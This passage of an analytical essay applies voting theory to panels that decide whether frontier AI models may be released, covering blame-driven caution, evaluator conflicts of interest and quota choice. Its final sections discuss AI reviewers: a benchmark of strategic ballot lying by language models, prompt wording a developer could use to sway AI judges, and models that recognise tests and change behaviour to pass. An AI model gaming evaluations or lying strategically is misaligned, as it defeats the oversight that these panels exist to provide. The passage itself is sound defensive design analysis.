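| Two good, three bad | 91% | 18.1 | 0 |

If the others vote on their own evidence, they report 4 or 2. A reviewer with good evidence affects the median only when the other four split evenly. In that case, three of the five sets of evidence are good, and she would want level 3 if she knew this. Her honest report of 4 would set the level at 4, so she does better to report 3, which sets it at 3.

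The proof for the median doesn't apply here because the other reports contain information about the model, so a reviewer's preferred level depends on them. The outcome can be poor even if nobody lies. With two good and three bad sets of evidence, the median is level 2, although all five reviewers would want no release if they saw all the evidence.

If the reviewers share their findings before voting, they all know that three sets of evidence are good and two are bad, and all five report 3. They can no longer learn anything from each other's votes, so the original proof applies again. For approve-or-refuse decisions, *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* shows that members with common aims who pool their evidence can decide as well as one person who holds all of it, whatever the quota.

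A designer can spot this problem by comparing reviewers' votes with their findings. Reviewers who regularly vote for more moderate levels than their findings support may be allowing for evidence they haven't seen. If an important finding arrives after the ballot, the panel should vote again.

### Blame for approving

Even reviewers who agree about the evidence may vote against deploying a model to protect themselves. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek analyse this behaviour mathematically in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*. Their example is Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure that they link to more than 140 deaths. Newspapers later singled out members of the FDA's advisory committee by how they had voted.

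In the model, every member gains $W$ from a correct approval and loses $C$ from a wrong one. Members who voted for a wrong approval also suffer blame, $K$. A refusal gives everybody zero, because nobody learns whether it was right. For a safety panel, a member approves only if

$$W\,P(\text{pivotal, safe}) - C\,P(\text{pivotal, unsafe}) \;\geq\; K\,P(\text{released, unsafe})$$

where all the probabilities take her own evidence into account. The left side counts only cases in which her vote changes the decision. The right side counts every unsafe release she voted for, including those that would have happened without her.

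On the illustrative panel, suppose one unsafe model in ten has a danger that no available test can reveal, so reviewers approve it as often as they approve a safe model. They still approve 30% of unsafe models overall. Let $W$ be 1 and $C$ be 20, and suppose the other reviewers vote on their evidence. The table shows how much blame a reviewer with good evidence can tolerate before she refuses anyway.

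| Panel and quota | Chance that she is pivotal if the model is safe | Most blame she will tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | 29% | 3.8 |
| 20-of-25 | 5.7% | 1.2 |
| 40-of-50 | 1.3% | 0.27 |

In the panel of five, the other four would have released the model without her in about 63% of the cases in which she would face blame. By refusing, she escapes the blame and usually does not change the decision. These figures also assume that she feels the public's whole loss. If she feels only a hundredth of it, she tolerates a hundredth as much blame.

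Midjord and colleagues prove that if even the pooled evidence of the whole profession is sometimes wrong, any blame, however small, makes a large enough panel refuse almost everything. This holds even if blame shrinks as more people share it, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If pooled evidence were always right in the end, which is far from true in AI evaluation, moderate blame would not have this effect, because wrong approvals would become rare as quickly as pivotal votes do.

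In their data on FDA committees, members are 1.3 percent less likely to vote for approval for each additional member on the committee, a difference of about 30 percent between the smallest and largest committees. This estimate comes from a simple regression, so it may partly reflect the FDA choosing larger committees for harder cases.

Blame can also push reviewers towards approval. In *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*, the published version of the model, Midjord, Rodriguez Barraquer and Valasek (2017) add blame for voting against an innovation that turns out well. A large committee may then approve too often or refuse too often, depending on which blame is greater. A safety panel probably faces more blame for approvals, since people rarely find out that a refused model was safe. That could change if a rival released a similar model without trouble.

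Sharing evidence does not remove this kind of caution under most quotas, because each member still hopes that the others will approve without her. Requiring unanimity removes it in the model, because no member can benefit from a release without approving it and risking blame. The panel is then no more cautious than a single member who faces the same blame, though that may still be too cautious.

Where unanimity would refuse too many safe models, a small panel is the simplest protection. Seeded cases also help, because they reveal wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. The designer should be careful how she recognises good work on them, however, because Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer find that rewarding members for votes that match the truth is generally not enough to make a large committee use its information well. The reward also has to depend on what the committee decided and whether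 the decision was right. Such rewards could be praise rather than money, but to use them the panel would still need to learn the truth about each model.

Reviewers may be voting to avoid blame if they refuse approval without an adverse finding to support the refusal, or if their final votes are stricter than their sealed provisional verdicts.

### Open and secret votes

Secret votes may protect reviewers from blame, but they can introduce a different bias. Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, finds that when outsiders can't see individual votes, members who want to advance their careers vote more often for the outcome the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often. A secret 4-of-5 vote on release could therefore make approval harder than the quota alone would. Levy also finds that secret voting can lead to better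 decisions than open voting if the designer chooses a rule that suits it. For a safety panel, that might mean a lower quota.

Openness has its own drawbacks. Levy's *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (2007) discusses the concern that members hide their private views when the public is watching. Members may also hold the real discussion elsewhere. Swank and Visser's *Is transparency to no avail?* (2007) examines committees whose members make deals in pre-meetings.

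*Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* describes another model by Visser and Swank, also from 2007, in which members deliberate and want outsiders to think them well informed. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right. The members present a united front and lean towards the decision that looked less likely beforehand, because reaching it suggests they all had good information. On a panel that releases most AI models, this could lead to too many refusals. Adding members weakens this effect but worsens the problem of blame.

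A 5–0 vote on an AI model with mixed findings may be a united front of this kind. The designer can record each reviewer's provisional verdict for the final decision-maker and whoever appoints the panel, and publish the tally and the reasons without names. Outsiders can then check the argument but cannot single out a reviewer. This seems a reasonable compromise, although none of these theoretical models tests it.

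### Reviewers with a stake in the result

An employee may fear for her job if she opposes a launch, and a competitor may want to delay one. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer, because they can't study an unreleased model unless the developer lets them.

METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR says it takes no other payment from these companies or their staff and controls its own research methods. The consulting firm Accenture is providing embedded evaluators to Anthropic and also has a business relationship with another part of the company to promote its AI tools. Neither firm's press release mentioned the possible conflict.

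Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, reported that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A policy head at Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

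The four assessors that OpenAI chose in November also have an interest in future work. thezvi notes that OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which may count in its favour. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings, though none of this shows that any evaluator has done so.

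A slight lean towards release does little harm if only one reviewer has it. If she approves one in five of the models on which her evidence is bad, the false release rate under the 4-of-5 quota rises from 3.1% to 4.1%. If all five reviewers do this, it rises to 12%. A shared dependence on the developer is therefore more dangerous than one conflicted reviewer. It is also hard to detect from the votes, because each reviewer would approve 44% of unsafe models instead of 30%, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in 30 seeded cases. It helps to compare how an evaluator treats different developers, particularly those that do and don't control its future access.

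#### What biased experts can still reveal

In the working paper *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (1999, published as an article in 2002), Wolinsky considers experts whose preferences are similar to each other's but very different from the decision-maker's. If the decision-maker can't commit to a rule in advance and the experts can't talk to each other, she learns nothing useful from them.

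Suppose all five reviewers act as if a false release were only 0.4 times as bad as a false refusal. Their κ is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so they want a model released if at least three of the five sets of evidence are good. The decision-maker's κ is 5, so she needs four. If she believed the reports, a reviewer with bad evidence would change the decision only when exactly three of the other four reviewers had good evidence. In that case the reviewer would want the model released, so she would claim that her own evidence was good. When every reviewer reasons like this, the reports are worthless and the decision-maker refuses every model.

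Letting the reviewers confer reduces the loss from 1 to 0.82. They recommend release when at least three have good evidence, which is about 6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. That ratio is just high enough for the decision-maker to accept the recommendation. Wolinsky finds that restricting discussion to certain groups can bring out even more information. If the decision-maker can commit to a rule beforehand, she can sometimes get her best outcome in all but one state of the evidence.

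Committing to the wrong binding quota can backfire. The table shows how these five reviewers would vote if they all used the same strategy and considered when their own votes would decide the outcome.

| Binding quota | What they do with bad evidence | Unsafe model passes | Loss at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | Refuse | 16% | 0.82 |
| 4-of-5 | Approve 36% of the time | 26% | 1.3 |
| 5-of-5 | Always approve | 100% | 5 |

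Raising the quota makes things worse because a reviewer is then pivotal only if more of her colleagues approve, and she infers more good evidence from their approvals. Under unanimity she approves everything, even when she knows that her colleagues do too, because one bad set of evidence isn't enough to make her reject. Real reviewers probably reason less strategically, but a designer shouldn't assume that a stricter quota will compensate for a panel that favours the developer.

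Varying the reviewers' interests is better. *A Model Of Expertise* finds that when two perfectly informed experts advise in turn, consulting both never helps if they lean the same way and always helps if they lean in opposite directions. But the decision-maker has to know roughly how they lean. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) shows that one expert can be better than two if the decision-maker is worried enough about extreme bias.

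What an expert can prove matters as well. According to *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023), Wolinsky showed that experts whose interests differ enough from the decision-maker's cannot persuade her if each can verify only the information that goes against his bias. An evaluator who wants a release is in much the same position, because she can prove that a model is dangerous by demonstrating an attack but can't prove that no attack exists. A competitor who wants a refusal can prove what he wants to report. The panel could therefore invite competitors to submit attacks for independent checking, without giving them a vote or access to trade secrets.

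The most useful change for evaluators who depend on access is to settle their access before the review and guarantee that it will continue whatever they conclude. The rule can also exclude approvals from reviewers who had less than a fixed minimum time with the model. This gives a developer in a hurry a reason to hand the model over early.

### Reviewers who are honest anyway

Some people vote honestly even when another vote would serve them better. In Guarnaschelli and colleagues' experiment, people in groups of six voted against their own evidence less often than theory predicted, and most people in Goeree and Yariv's experiment told the truth in discussion even when their interests conflicted. Confusion or mistakes could explain part of this, and the stakes were far lower than in a frontier model release, so these results are only modest evidence that people prefer to be honest.

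The benefit depends on the quota. The table shows the loss for five reviewers who all favour release as before (κ = 0.1). Some of them always vote on their own evidence, and the rest vote strategically, all using the same strategy.

| Honest reviewers | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Two | 0.82 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.82 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| Five | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

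Honest reviewers help most under unanimity, because one refusal is enough to stop a release. Under the 4-of-5 quota, two honest reviewers make the outcome slightly worse. The other three expect those two to refuse, so when their own evidence is bad they approve 73% of models, up from 36%. Honest reviewers make no difference under majority rule, because everyone already votes on the evidence.

Honesty doesn't always help when reviewers share the designer's aims, because their strategic voting can partly correct a badly chosen quota.

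A reviewer who wants to be right may also fail to report her evidence honestly. *When voters like to be right* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2021) studies voters who care whether their own vote is correct as well as what the group decides. Suppose a reviewer cares only about her own vote. If the prior chance that a model is unsafe is 20%, bad evidence makes it more likely unsafe than safe, so she votes against deployment. If fewer than one model in eight is unsafe, a model is still more likely safe than unsafe even after bad evidence, so she approves everything. A designer who praises reviewers for their accuracy rate could cause this behaviour by accident, and should therefore score mistakes on safe and unsafe models separately.

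### AI systems as reviewers

It is not yet clear whether language models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to test this but reports no results for any language model.

The benchmark has 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. It uses five voting rules: plurality, Borda (points by rank), approval, instant-runoff and Copeland (pairwise majorities). A lie would help the model in exactly half the elections. The model is given its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. In one prompt it is told to vote sincerely, and in another to get the best winner it can. A third prompt stresses the value of honesty, and the fourth describes the model as an expert in voting theory. Testing four models produces 9,600 responses.

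A program tries every possible ballot, at most 120 rankings or 32 approval sets, to find whether a lie would help and which lie is best. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues publish three baselines for comparison.

| Ballot | Finds a helpful lie when one exists | Finds the best result | Departs from sincere voting when no lie would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sincere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 22% | 21% | 93% |
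| Best possible | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A model that found helpful lies less than 22% of the time would be worse than chance at manipulation, though it might just be honest. The last column helps distinguish strategic voters from confused ones. Random ballots succeed least often under Borda (13%) and most often under instant-runoff (30%), so comparisons between rules have to account for these different chance rates.

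Related evidence suggests that models can be trained to manipulate voting methods. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks on eight methods. When the networks had limited information about the other voters, Borda was comparatively easy for them to manipulate and instant-runoff comparatively hard. These were small networks built for the task, so the result is little evidence of what a general language model would do unprompted.

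For now, unstable votes may be a bigger problem than strategic ones. *FlockVote* (2025) used language models to simulate voters in US presidential elections and found the models extremely sensitive to small changes in wording. Changing the order of the options made some simulated swing voters reverse their votes. A developer who writes the reviewers' prompt could exploit this, and since AI judges share many errors, one misleading phrase might sway several of them at once.

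A designer can run each AI reviewer with several wordings and option orders, and count the results as one vote. If the verdict keeps changing, the reviewer should abstain. She can also withhold the other ballots and the quota, because a model that doesn't know them has little basis for strategic voting. Seeded cases are less reliable with AI reviewers than with people. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models recognising tests and changing their behaviour to pass, and an AI reviewer might do the same.

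### Which rules hold up

The table assumes the illustrative panel unless it mentions a larger one.

| Departure | What holds up | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wants all or nothing | Any approval quota with only two options | Every quota over several levels; unanimity is easiest to exploit and the median hardest |
| Preferred levels depend on colleagues' evidence | The median, once reviewers have shared that evidence | The median before they have shared it |
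| Reviewers fear blame for approving | Small panels; unanimity after sharing evidence | Large panels with any lower quota |
| One reviewer always wants release | 4-of-5 or unanimity | 1-of-5 |
| One reviewer always wants refusal | 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 | Unanimity |
| All reviewers lean strongly towards release and vote strategically | 3-of-5, though it barely beats refusing every model | 4-of-5 and unanimity |
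| The same panel, but two or three reviewers are always honest | Unanimity | 4-of-5 |
| AI reviewers' votes change with the wording | Any suitable quota, if each vote combines several wordings | Any quota that relies on a single prompt |
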